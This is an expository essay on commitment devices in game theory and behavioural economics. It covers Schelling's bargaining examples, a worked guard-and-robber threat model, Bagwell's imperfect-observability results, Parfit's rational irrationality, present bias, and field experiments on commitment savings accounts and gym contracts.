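The classic account of this defence comes from economics. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." One of his examples is the sale of a house. The seller knows that the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so she won't believe him if he says his limit is $16,000. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.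 By making every higher price worse for himself, the buyer has saved up to $4,000.

The same idea protects people from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. A robber who believes the sign has no reason to threaten the driver. A time lock on a bank vault similarly protects the bank's staff, who can't open the vault early however frightened they are. The secret ballot protects voters because a thug who threatens a voter can't find out whether she obeyed. The secrecy has to be compulsory, or the thug could order her to show him her ballot. It therefore also binds voters who would like to sell their votes.

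Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the 1960 book that includes this essay with leading John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, to ask who can make firm commitments.

### Working the threat backward

A guard has the key to a safe that holds 100, and she counts the loss of the money as her own. A robber can threaten to harm her unless she hands it over. Making the threat costs him 5, and the harm would be as bad for her as losing 300. Before he decides whether to threaten her, she can destroy the key at a cost of 10. For now, we assume that the robber carries out every threat he makes. In each pair below, the guard's result comes first and the robber's second.

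| | Robber threatens | Robber stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Guard keeps the key | −100, 95 | 0, 0 |
| Guard destroys the key | −310, −5 | −10, 0 |

Backward induction starts with the guard's last choice. If she has the key and the robber threatens her, she loses 100 by paying or 300 by refusing, so she pays. The robber predicts this and threatens her, because he gains 100 − 5 = 95. If he sees that the key is gone, he knows that a threat would cost him 5 and bring in nothing, so he stays away. The guard therefore loses 100 if she keeps the key and 10 if she destroys it, so she destroys it. She would do the same at any cost below 100.

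The guard's safety depends on the robber losing 5 when he makes a threat. If he lost nothing by threatening a guard without a key, she would have to hope that he didn't bother.

In the table, destroying the key makes the guard worse off by 210 in the left column and by 10 in the right. She should therefore never destroy it if the robber's decision has nothing to do with the key, but here he decides by looking at it. The sure-loss test compares plans state by state, so it gives the wrong answer if the tester counts the robber's decision as a state of the world. If the tester counts his decision as a result of what the guard does, she passes, because she loses 10 instead of 100.

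The guard could also get the same protection and still keep her key. Schelling points out that a person can gain from having one of her own outcomes made worse. Suppose the guard signs a contract under which she forfeits 250 if she ever opens the safe for a robber. She would then lose 350 by giving in and 300 by refusing, so she would refuse. A robber who knows about the contract stays away, and she never has to pay the 250. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes a public version of this tactic, in which a potential victim announces that she will never give in, so she would lose credibility by giving in. The essay cites the United States' policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists.

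A contract is easier to undo than a melted key, though. In his house example, Schelling notes that the seller could find the person who took the buyer's bet and offer him a small sum to cancel it. A robber might likewise persuade whoever holds the guard's contract to release her from it, and then she would be as easy to rob as before.

### A commitment that nobody notices

If a truck driver has no key and no sign on his truck saying so, a robber may hurt him for refusing to do something he can't do. The guard has the same problem if she destroys her key and the robber doesn't notice. He threatens her, she can't open the safe, and she loses 10 + 300 = 310.

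Let $q$ be the probability that the robber sees that the key is gone. Suppose he stays away if he sees this and threatens her if he doesn't. Destroying the key is better than keeping it and paying 100 when

$$-10-300(1-q)>-100,\quad\text{that is, when } q>0.7$$

If he notices nine times in ten, she loses 40 on average, much less than the 100 she would lose by keeping the key. If he notices half the time, she loses 160 and should have kept it. The threshold also depends on how violent the robber is. If the harm were 900 instead of 300, he would have to notice with probability above 0.9 for destroying the key to be worthwhile. So a guard facing a more violent robber has to be surer that he will notice, even though she may feel a stronger urge to destroy the key.

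People seem to learn that a commitment must be visible. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), pairs of players divided 100 points. Each player demanded a number of points, and both got nothing if the demands totaled more than 100. Player A went first, and player B could choose in advance not to see A's demand. If B is going to look, A can demand 99, expecting B to settle for the last point. If A knows that B won't look, A can't count on B to give way, and an even split is the natural result.

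When A could see whether B had chosen to look, fewer than 40% of the B players avoided looking in the first round, but more than 85% did so by the end of fifteen rounds. When A couldn't see B's choice, the share who avoided looking settled at around 10%. Most players therefore gave up information only when A could see them do it. They needed practice before they did this, which suggests that the value of limiting one's own options isn't obvious to most people at first.

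### Bagwell's problem with imperfect observation

The calculation that gave 0.7 assumes that the robber believes what he sees. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that when players also reason about why they see what they see, even a slight chance of error in observing the first player's move removes the advantage of moving first.

The guard's game shows how this happens. Suppose a spy tells the robber whether the key is still there, and is right 99 times in 100 in either case. In an equilibrium, neither side would want to change its plan given the other's plan. There can't be an equilibrium in which the robber is certain that the guard has destroyed the key. If he were certain, he would treat any report that the key is still there as a mistake and stay away. But if he is going to stay away whatever the spy reports, the guard should keep the key and save 10.

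If the robber is certain that the guard has kept the key, he will treat his spy's report that it is gone as a mistake and threaten her. Since he would threaten her either way, she would lose 310 by destroying the key and only 100 by keeping it, so she keeps it. This is the only equilibrium in which both sides follow a definite plan. The guard loses 100, just as she would if the robber had no spy, even though the spy is almost always right.

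Bagwell's conclusion is correct for definite plans, which game theorists call pure strategies. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that players may also randomise. If they can, the game Bagwell analysed always has an equilibrium close to full commitment when errors are rare.

In the guard's game, with a spy who is right 99% of the time, the guard destroys the key with probability 0.9995. The robber stays away when the spy reports that the key is gone, and threatens the guard about one time in ten when the spy reports that it is still there. Because the guard hardly ever keeps the key, a report that it is still there is wrong 19 times in 20. The robber's expected gain from a threat that succeeds is therefore 95/20 = 4.75, which equals his expected loss from one that fails, so he does equally well by threatening or staying away. The guard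 loses about 10.3 on average whether she destroys the key or keeps it, so she has no reason to change her plan either. The small risk of error adds 0.3 to her average loss, rather than 90.

Other replies show how general this is. In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) computed every equilibrium of Bagwell's example, where the first player gets 5 if the second player sees the commitment perfectly and 4 if there is no commitment. When observations are 99% accurate, there are three equilibria, and in one of them the first player commits with high probability. An equilibrium of that kind exists whenever accuracy is at least 75%. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to any number of players and found that, setting aside games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome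 that rational players could reach with perfect observation survives small errors in observation.

The theory therefore allows a guard to lose either 100 or about 10, and doesn't by itself determine which to expect. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students. A first player could commit to a move that would benefit her if the second player believed she had made it. The players then drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the second player got a true or a false report of her move. With 1% false reports, 13 of the 20 first players committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% false reports, the number rose from 7 to 14. It also rose in a separate ten-round session with 10% false reports, from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11.

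The second players rarely reasoned in the way that Bagwell's argument requires. They received 212 reports that the first player had committed, and acted as if she hadn't in only 16 of those cases. Once the first players learned this, committing paid. The students were playing for small sums and the game involved no threats, so a robber with more at stake might reason further. But the experiment suggests that commitment can still work when reports are sometimes wrong, because people believe what they see.

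According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment also loses its value in many standard games if the second player has to pay even a small amount to observe the first player's move. A robber who is certain that the key is gone won't pay to check, so the guard gains nothing by destroying it. The same paper finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. In Pelosse's (2024) *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the second player in a contest chooses how precisely to observe, at a cost. The contest then has an equilibrium with randomised choices in which commitment keeps all its value.

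The guard can also address the problem herself by choosing evidence that she couldn't produce if she still had the key. Bagwell's argument needs errors in both directions, so that a robber who gets a report of a missing key can dismiss it. Suppose the guard nails the melted key to her door. The robber may overlook it, but he can't see it there if she hasn't melted it. If he does see it, he knows that a threat will lose him 5 and gain him nothing. If he would notice a melted key with probability above 0.7, she does better to melt it, so keeping the key while he always threatens her is no longer an equilibrium. This uses Schelling's observation that it is easier to prove something true than something false.

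### Paying the robber is rational

Suppose the robber arrives before the guard has thought about any of this. She still has the key, and when he makes his threat, she hands over the 100. By her own preferences this is the right choice, because she would have lost 300 by refusing. The robber has also exploited her. He profits by 95 because he can predict that she will choose the smaller loss, and he leaves her 100 worse off than if he had never come.

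He didn't need to find a defect in her preferences or beliefs. She ranks her options completely and consistently, and she may know everything he knows. A money pump works on a trader that would choose differently with better preferences, but better preferences wouldn't help her unless they made her care less about the harm or the money.

If she had no earlier chance to destroy the key, she passes the sure-loss test and the test of ex ante optimality, since no available plan would have done better. If she did have the chance, and knew that the robber was coming and would notice the key was gone, she fails both, because she could have lost 10 instead of 100. But her mistake was keeping the key, and paying was still right once the robber had threatened her.

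The time-consistency test doesn't distinguish a guard who destroys the key from one who still has it when the robber comes. Thinking ahead, either guard would pay up to 100 not to have the key at that point. Both therefore fail the test, although the robber exploits the guard who has the key and gets nothing from the one who destroyed it. Armstrong expects agents to be time-consistent except in cases involving game theory, and this case shows why the exception is needed.

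Once the robber has made his threat, he and the guard are both better off if she pays than if she refuses, so their exchange could look like a deal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* accepts that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same payoff structure, but distinguishes them by comparing the result with a default, perhaps what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. A trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to make the victim worse off than the default unless she pays. By this standard, the robber's threat is extortion, because without it the guard would have kept her 100.

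The baseline is less clear in other cases. The essay mentions laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If the baseline is that a selfish person wouldn't help, such a law is technically extortion, although most people have reason to want it. The guard's case is easier, but anyone who calls an agent exploited has to choose a baseline, and the agent's preferences alone don't determine it.

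Paying may also cost the guard more than she hands over today, because other robbers may come if they hear that she paid. Suppose that paying today will bring two more robbers, who will take 100 each, and that refusing would keep them away. Paying then costs her 300 in total, the same as refusing. A guard who refuses may look stubborn to someone who sees only the first robbery, but she could be choosing as carefully as the guard who pays.

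### If the robber commits first

So far the robber has carried out every threat, but he may have no reason to. Suppose that harming the guard would add 20 to his losses, perhaps because of the risk of arrest. After she refuses, he can leave with a loss of 5 or harm her and lose 25, so he would leave. If the guard knows this, she refuses. If the robber knows that she will refuse, he never makes the threat, and she keeps both the key and the money.

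Schelling regards such threats as distinctive because the person making one doesn't want to carry it out, either before the victim refuses or afterward, but does want to bind himself to doing so. The robber might stake his reputation on it, or hand the job to an accomplice who gets paid only for following through. He might also try to seem mad. In one of Schelling's examples, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

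Both sides can therefore gain by giving up control, and the result can depend on who does it first. If the guard destroys the key and the robber sees this before he has bound himself, he stays away. If he binds himself first and she finds out while she still has the key, she should pay, because she would now lose 310 by destroying it. Schelling compares this with the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. Each side wants to leave that chance to the other. For example, a driver who is visibly going too fast to stop forces the other driver to give way.

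Sometimes both sides bind themselves before either knows what the other has done. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post, each of whom can make a final offer by signing a letter. If their letters cross, each has made an offer that the other can't accept, and there is no sale. The result is much worse for the guard if she destroys the key while the robber binds himself to harm her unless she pays. Neither can back out, so she loses 310 and he loses 25.

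The guard and the robber may each have had good reason to take the risk. If she thought he would see the missing key in time with probability above 0.7, destroying it was her best choice, even though it turned out badly. Once a threat has failed, both would like to undo their commitments but may be unable to. If the robber lets her off, he damages the reputation he staked on his threat. The risk that both sides commit before hearing from each other can also discourage people from committing at all.

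*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a robber and a victim who can predict each other perfectly. The victim might refuse to give in, so that the robber predicts this and makes no threat. It is just as plausible that the robber commits to carrying out his threat, so that the victim predicts this and pays. The essay finds no obvious solution, and it isn't clear that better prediction on both sides would help either of them.

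Being able to bind oneself can even be a disadvantage. Schelling describes a game in which one player can threaten the other into a commitment she would rather not make. A guard who could set the time lock, for instance, would be less safe than one who couldn't, because the robber could order her to set it to open at midnight and then return at that time.

She may also be safer if she is out of reach. Schelling suggests, admitting that it may be impractical, that a law requiring a kidnap victim's friends and relatives to be confined would make ransom less profitable, since the kidnapper would have nobody to send his demand to. But if the robber has already bound himself and sent the threat, being away when it arrives won't protect anyone.

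### Taking a drug to defeat a robber

A victim can also make threats useless by changing how he will respond to them. In an example from Parfit (1984), a robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes, and the police can't arrive for fifteen. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family to stop them from reporting his license plate number. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious.

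The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling around the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. No threat will now make him open the safe, so all the robber can do is run away. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since a man in that state seems unlikely to write down the robber's license plate number.

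Parfit concludes that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it is rational for the man to take the drug. The man's acts while drugged are still irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, and uses it to reject the idea that if it was rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, acting on it can't be irrational. The man would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but that doesn't make it sensible to ask someone to torture him.

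So it can be rational to make yourself irrational, but this is more drastic than destroying a key. The guard loses one option and keeps her judgment about everything else, while the drugged man can still open the safe but can't be trusted with any decision. He might hurt himself or his children before the police arrive. Parfit keeps this risk small by giving him no gun. A time lock on the safe would have protected him better, if he could have installed one and made sure the robber knew about it.

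The drug's effects also have to be visible. If the father looked normal, the robber would carry on as before, and a child might die while the father asked for more. Pretending to be mad would avoid the drug's risks, but the robber knows that any sane victim would have a reason to pretend. Schelling similarly says that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man.

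Taking the drug is ex ante optimal as long as the drug is less dangerous than the robber. But someone who came in a minute later would see only a father acting against everything he cares about. Each of his choices is bad when judged alone, so the observer could easily mistake him for an agent that an adversary had driven insane. To tell the difference, the observer has to know who gave the father the drug and what the father expected it to do.

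### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

Philosophers disagree about how far the good reasons for binding oneself also justify what one does afterward. The question was urgent during the Cold War. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) describes a 1950s view that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that a serious threat of nuclear retaliation could still be rational.

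As MacIntosh (2013) explains, David Gauthier holds that an act that doesn't serve a person's aims can still be rational if forming the intention to do it leads other people to serve those aims. His 1984 theory covered both assurances, such as a promise to cooperate, and threats to retaliate. His later theory, in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), covers only assurances.

Parfit tests this kind of view with two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb that could destroy them both, and has become someone who always carries out threats. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off the bomb. The slave then makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, and lets the master see the change. This is rational because a master who knows his threats won't work has no reason to make them, so the slave goes free.

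Then the master forgets for a moment, and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave gets him a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, as he has trained himself to do, and they both die. Parfit says that it was rational for him to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one, since doing so was disastrous for him and better for nobody. Parfit (2001) returns to the example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a reply to Gauthier, and argues again that having a disposition may be best for someone without its being rational to act on it.

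A defender of the former slave could answer that a disposition to ignore threats wouldn't have freed him if it gave way whenever a threat was serious, because the master would have seen the weakness and kept him. That is true, but Parfit can accept it, because it explains only why the man was right to acquire the disposition, not what he gains by refusing to give up the coconut. The answer is stronger if we should judge the whole policy instead of the single act. That view matters most for agents who rely on policies chosen in advance instead of locks.

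The guard who destroys her key avoids this dispute. She too may be unlucky, if the robber doesn't notice that the key is gone and threatens her anyway. She will then suffer the harm, but unlike the man with the coconut, she can't give in, so no one could call her irrational for refusing.

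## A person who pays to limit later choices

Ulysses was protecting himself from his own later choice, unlike the guard, who destroyed her key because of a robber. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Strotz used that order as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), which he believed was the first economic analysis of the problem.

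Strotz imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over the rest of her life and gives less weight to more distant pleasures. Even if everything turns out as she expected, she usually won't keep to her plan, because the weight she gives a date depends on how far away it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes.

The exception is a person who discounts at a constant rate. Suppose each year counts for 10% less than the year before it. In 1956 she gives 1958 nine tenths of the weight she gives 1957. In 1957 she still does, so she divides her goods between the two years as she had planned. Strotz showed that no other way of discounting by distance has this property. A date $t$ years away must have the weight

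$$\lambda(t)=k^{t}$$

where $k$ is a constant, 0.9 in this example.

Anyone else will later want to depart from her plan. If she doesn't expect this, she becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. If she does, she can precommit, by ruling out a later option or arranging a penalty for choosing it. Or she can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow, as a sophisticated agent does by backward induction. Strotz saw precommitment in many ordinary arrangements, including army enlistment and Christmas Clubs, which paid low interest but held savers to a schedule of deposits. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

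### What a lock is worth

Economists now often describe this kind of impatience with a simpler formula. A person with present bias gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies everything later by the same factor, $\beta$:

$$U_t=u_t+\beta\,(u_{t+1}+u_{t+2}+\cdots)$$

Let $\beta$ be 0.5. A saver can spend some money at date 1, for a benefit of 60 then, or save it, for a benefit of 100 at date 2. At date 0 both benefits are in the future, so she values spending at 30 and saving at 50, and she wants to save. At date 1 the 60 is immediate and the 100 still counts as only 50, so she spends, even though she has learned nothing new since date 0.

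If she is sophisticated, she predicts this at date 0. A lock on the money would raise the value of her prospects from 30 to 50, so she would pay up to 20 for it. If the locksmith let her pay at date 1, she would agree to pay up to 40, because she gives half weight to later payments too. Strotz noticed that American car dealers attracted buyers in the same way, by asking for no payment in the first two months.

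Instead of buying a lock, she could agree to pay an immediate fine if she spends. The table shows what happens in each case, excluding any fee for the lock.

| Arrangement | What she does | Value to her at date 0 | Value to her at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spends | 30 | 60 |
| Lock | Saves | 50 | 50 |
| Fine of 5 | Spends and pays the fine | 27.5 | 55 |
| Fine of 15 | Saves | 50 | 50 |

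With a fine of 5, spending is still worth 55 to her at date 1, so she spends and pays the fine. With a fine of 15, spending is worth only 45, so she saves. Any fine above 10 works if it is due immediately, and she never has to pay it. If the bank instead added the 15 to a bill due at date 2, she would count it as 7.5 and spend anyway.

The lock is good for her by her preferences at date 0 and bad by her preferences at date 1. Strotz thought that economists had no neutral way to choose between the two, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." He compared her to a family of brothers who control an estate one after another, each with his own favourites. In practice, he suggested trusting people's plans for more distant years, which favours her preferences at date 0. The fine of 5 leaves her worse off by her preferences at both dates, so judging it doesn't require choosing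 between them.

Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. Suppose the saver may face an emergency at date 1 in which spending would be worth 200 to her. If the chance of this is 1 in 5, having no arrangement is worth 44 to her at date 0, a lock is worth 50, and a fine of 15 is worth 58.5, because she can pay the fine and use the money in an emergency. If the chance is above about 29%, she shouldn't accept the lock even if it were free.

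A naive saver has the same preferences but expects to save without help. She sees no reason to pay for a lock, so she passes the time-consistency test, which the sophisticated saver fails. But a dealer can exploit her. At date 0 she holds cash, and he charges her 10 to exchange it for a savings bond. At date 1 he charges her 5 to change it back. She has paid 15 to end up where she started, so she fails the sure-loss test. The sophisticated saver predicts the second exchange and refuses the first, unless the dealer can promise never to come back. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes a less vulnerable kind of person, whose tastes change but who never revises her plan. A resolute saver, who keeps to her plan without a lock, would also be safe and would not have to pay for one.

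### How one fine can help Ann and harm Beth

Many people are partly naive, meaning they know they will be tempted but underestimate how much. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin describe such a person with a second number, $\hat\beta$, the $\beta$ she expects to have in future. A fully sophisticated person has $\hat\beta=\beta$, and a fully naive one has $\hat\beta=1$.

Suppose Ann and Beth both have $\hat\beta=0.58$ and face the saver's choice. Each expects to value saving at 58 when date 1 comes, so each expects to spend the money unless something stops her. Each also thinks a fine of 5 would stop her, since it would cut the value of spending to 55. A bank charges 10 at date 0 for an account with this fine, and both sign up.

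Ann is right about herself. She saves, and by her preferences at date 0 she is 13.2 better off with the account than without it, even after the fee. Beth's real $\beta$ is 0.5, so she spends, pays the fine, and is 12.5 worse off by her preferences at date 0, while the bank collects 15 from her. Both signed the same contract for the same reason. The bank exploits Beth but not Ann, though it may not know which customer is which.

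A completely naive saver wouldn't buy this account, because she expects to save anyway. But she would accept an account that paid her 1 for opening it and fined her 9 for spending. At date 1, spending is worth 51 to her even after the fine, so she spends, and the bank gains 8. A fine of 11 would earn the bank nothing, because she would save. The most profitable fine is therefore slightly too small to make her save.

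*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) models savers who choose their own fines for failing to save. A saver may lose her income and have to pay the fine, so she wants the smallest one that will make her save. If she overestimates her patience even slightly, she picks a fine that is too small. In the paper's example, someone with a $\beta$ of 0.5 who thinks it is 0.52 would choose a fine just above 8, when she needs one above 10. She would default as surely as someone who had overestimated her patience by much more. A saver who knows that she is very impatient may refuse any fine, because one large enough to work would be too risky when she might lose her income.

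### Firms that profit from mistaken forecasts

Several economists have worked out what contracts firms would write for customers like Beth. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier began with firms that can charge both a flat fee and a price for each use. Suppose a gym spends 5 on each visit, and a customer expects to make eight visits a month, each worth 10 to her, but will make only four. For simplicity, assume the price doesn't affect how often she goes. If the gym charges 5 a visit, she will pay a flat fee of up to 40, and the gym keeps all of it as profit. If visits are free, she will pay up to 80, and the gym keeps 60 after spending 20 on her four visits. The gym earns 20 more because she pays an extra 40 to save 5 on each of eight visits but makes only four.

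People make the opposite mistake with goods they enjoy now and pay for later. A customer who expects to borrow 100 on a credit card but ends up borrowing 300 will underestimate what a higher interest rate will cost her. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that firms will price such goods above cost and goods like gym visits below cost. In both cases, firms also gain from late fees and from making it hard to leave, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew.

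A sophisticated customer might also want cheap visits, because a lower price at the door makes her more likely to go, so cheap visits don't prove that a gym is exploiting anyone. The records of real members are stronger evidence. According to John's review, DellaVigna and Malmendier found in American data that fewer than 20% of members on monthly contracts went often enough to justify the flat fee, and that the average member could have saved $600 over a membership.

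Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler studied a single seller whose customers' tastes will all change in the same way, though some customers expect the change more strongly than others. The seller does best by offering several contracts. Customers who expect the change buy a commitment, while those who think it unlikely in effect bet on their own behaviour. In the saver's case, a bank could sell the sophisticated customer a lock for nearly 20. It could offer the naive customer a reward of 5 at date 2 if she saves, in return for a fine of 7 at date 1 if she spends. She expects to save and collect the 5. But at date 1 she values saving with the reward at 52.5 and spending after the fine at 53, so she spends and pays the bank 7.

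Like the buyer who peeked into the sealed box, this bank knows something about the outcome that the customer doesn't. Gustafsson's rule against better-informed exploiters would therefore exclude the bet as evidence that her preferences are irrational. But the bank knows how she will behave, and she has years of evidence about that herself. If she has often failed to save, her error is harder to excuse than ignorance of what is in a box.

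Heidhues and Kőszegi, in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, applied these ideas to loans. In their model, a person borrows at date 0 and repays at dates 1 and 2. Lenders offer cheap basic terms that require quick repayment, with large penalties for delay. Suppose a loan costs the borrower 100 if she repays at date 1, or 190 if she waits until date 2. If her $\beta$ is 0.5, at date 1 she counts the 190 as 95, which is less than 100, so she waits. But if at date 0 she thinks her $\beta$ will be 0.53, she expects to count the 190 as 100.7 and to repay on time. She takes the loan expecting to pay 100 but pays 190, because she overestimated her $\beta$ by 0.03.

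The loss is so large because the penalty comes all at once. In an earlier draft, the authors suggested that the law could help borrowers by banning such sudden penalties, for example by requiring lenders to charge for delay in proportion to the amount delayed. A borrower who slightly misjudged herself would then tend to make only a small mistake.

Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that lenders compete, which makes exploitation harder to identify. Competition pushes lenders to use their penalty income to offer cheaper basic terms that attract more customers. A borrower can therefore lose a great deal even though her lender makes no unusual profit overall, because the lender may already have spent its gain from her penalty on winning her business.

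### When temptation itself is the cost

All these savers want a lock because it will change what they do. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed that someone might pay for a lock even if she would have saved without it, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. In their theory, she has preferences over menus of later options, and her value for a menu $x$ is

$$W(x)=\max_{a\in x}\,[u(a)+v(a)]-\max_{b\in x}v(b)$$

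Here $u$ measures how good an option would be if it were the only one, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest $u + v$. The last term is the $v$ of the most tempting option on the menu.

Suppose saving has a $u$ of 50 and a $v$ of 0, while spending has a $u$ of 30 and a $v$ of 15. If she can only save, her menu is worth 50. If she can do either, she saves, because $u + v$ is 50 for saving and 45 for spending, but the menu is worth only 50 − 15 = 35. She would pay up to 15 for a lock that doesn't change what she does with the money. If the $v$ of spending were 25, its $u + v$ would be 55 and she would give in. The menu with both options would then be worth 55 − 25 = 30, and she would pay up to 20 for the lock, like the saver with present bias.

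This person's preferences need not change between date 0 and date 1. Her ranking of menus is stable, she predicts her choice correctly, and she doesn't regret buying the lock when it is time to spend. She still fails the time-consistency test, but like the owner whose spare key is costly to guard, she is only avoiding something worse. Buying the lock for 5 spares her from resisting a temptation of 15, so she ends up with 45 instead of 35. She passes the sure-loss test as long as "saving after a struggle" and "saving in peace" count as different outcomes.

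Allowing that difference raises the old worry that a theorist could explain any payment by inventing a suitable discomfort. But the theory makes one distinctive prediction, which is that some people who would resist a temptation anyway should still pay to have it removed. A sophisticated person with present bias would pay nothing for a lock that didn't change her behaviour. In a laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert, people doing a tedious task could give up access to a tempting story. John reports that 38% did so when it was free and 26% when it cost them something. Toussaert estimated that between 23% and 36% of participants behave consistently but find it uncomfortable to resist temptation.

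### A savings account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested the demand for commitment with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, then offered 710 randomly chosen ones an account that blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a date or an amount she had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so customers gained nothing from it except the restriction. Of the 710, 202 accepted, and most of those also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock, although it was easy to break open.

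After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8. The average includes everyone who turned the account down.

The survey had also asked people whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then whether they would rather have 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27% were more impatient about the near choice than the distant one, as present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account. The pattern among men was similar but too weak to rule out chance. About 20% were more patient about the near choice than the distant one. Ashraf and colleagues think most of those answers were noise, partly because such answers didn't predict who would open an account.

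Some customers may have been locking the money away from their families instead of from themselves. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary from a poverty research network, describes a follow-up in which offering the account also raised an index of women's power over household decisions. A woman who tells her husband that the bank won't release the money is using Schelling's kind of commitment. She may know that she could have saved it without the account if she lived alone.

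Many accounts also did little, despite the large average effect. John points out that half the customers in this study made no deposits after the first, and that only 6 of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within a year. Those who had chosen an amount and stopped saving couldn't get their first deposit back.

### Savers who chose fines that were too small

John tested the theory of small fines in an experiment with another Philippine bank. The study began with 913 people on low or middle incomes. The bank's marketers offered everyone they could reach in this sample a free ordinary account and help with a personal savings plan. Half of the sample could also make the plan binding by promising regular deposits and naming a fine to pay if they fell three deposits behind. The fine had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals, and the bank gave it to charity. A quarter of the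 sample could instead open an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest were a control group.

Of the 423 people who received the offer of a binding plan, 114 accepted. By the goal date, about four and a half months later, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, while the offer of blocked withdrawals had raised them by 148 pesos. The control group had saved 27 pesos on average. A bank looking at those averages would call the binding plan a success, even though 63 of the 114 people who accepted it, or 55%, defaulted and paid a fine. For most of them, the fine was about a day's wage.

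Emergencies could explain some of the defaults, since even a saver who knows herself well may lose her job, but they were far too rare to explain so many early ones. In John's survey, they struck about 2.8% of people a week. They would have caused defaults throughout the savings period, yet 35 of the 63 defaulters made no deposits after the opening one. The fines suggest another cause, because about 80% of those who signed had chosen the smallest fine the bank allowed, as people would if they thought they needed only a little help.

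John also tried to measure self-knowledge directly. The survey asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers, valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. John treated a large gap between the two answers as a sign of self-knowledge among people who had also shown present bias in choices about money. These people were less likely to sign up for the binding plan, but those who did tended to choose larger fines than others who signed up.

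The measure is indirect and few people signed, but the results fit the theory better than the common assumption that people who take up commitments know themselves best. Beth signs because she thinks a small fine will be enough, while someone who knows her own weakness may sensibly decline.

The bank gave the fines to charity, so it didn't profit from them and didn't exploit the defaulters. If the bank had kept the fines, the same customers would have made the same choices and been exploited. An observer therefore needs to know who receives the fine as well as how the customer chose it.

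John's review shows that defaults are common in other studies too, although the rates vary a good deal:

| What people committed to do | Accepted the commitment | Followed through, among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a nicotine test after six months | 11% | 34% |
| Never go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Attend a doctor's visit paid for in advance | 14% | 34% |
| Deposit a future tax refund in a locked account | 37% | 43% |
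| Meet a target for data entry at work | 36% | 97% |

Failing to follow through isn't always a bad result. The smokers who failed the nicotine test lost 277 pesos on average, but the offer raised the share of people who quit by 3 percentage points, and some of those who failed may have smoked less while trying to quit. The data-entry workers set themselves modest targets and stood to lose half a day's earnings if they missed them. Their success is what we would expect from the saver example if the fine were well above 10.

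### Contracts to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, doubted that signing up for a commitment was good evidence of present bias, so they ran a test with members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 12 visits in the next four weeks. Someone who knows she will be lazy might prefer the conditional payment, because it gives her a reason to go. They also asked members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made 11 visits or fewer. The full experiment had 1,248 participants, some of whom answered similar questions about 8 and 16 visits.

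About half the members chose the contract for 12 or more visits. When the researchers assigned it at random to some members, it increased visits by 3.5 on average among those who had wanted it. Many earlier researchers would have concluded from these results alone that people understood their own weakness and had found a remedy.

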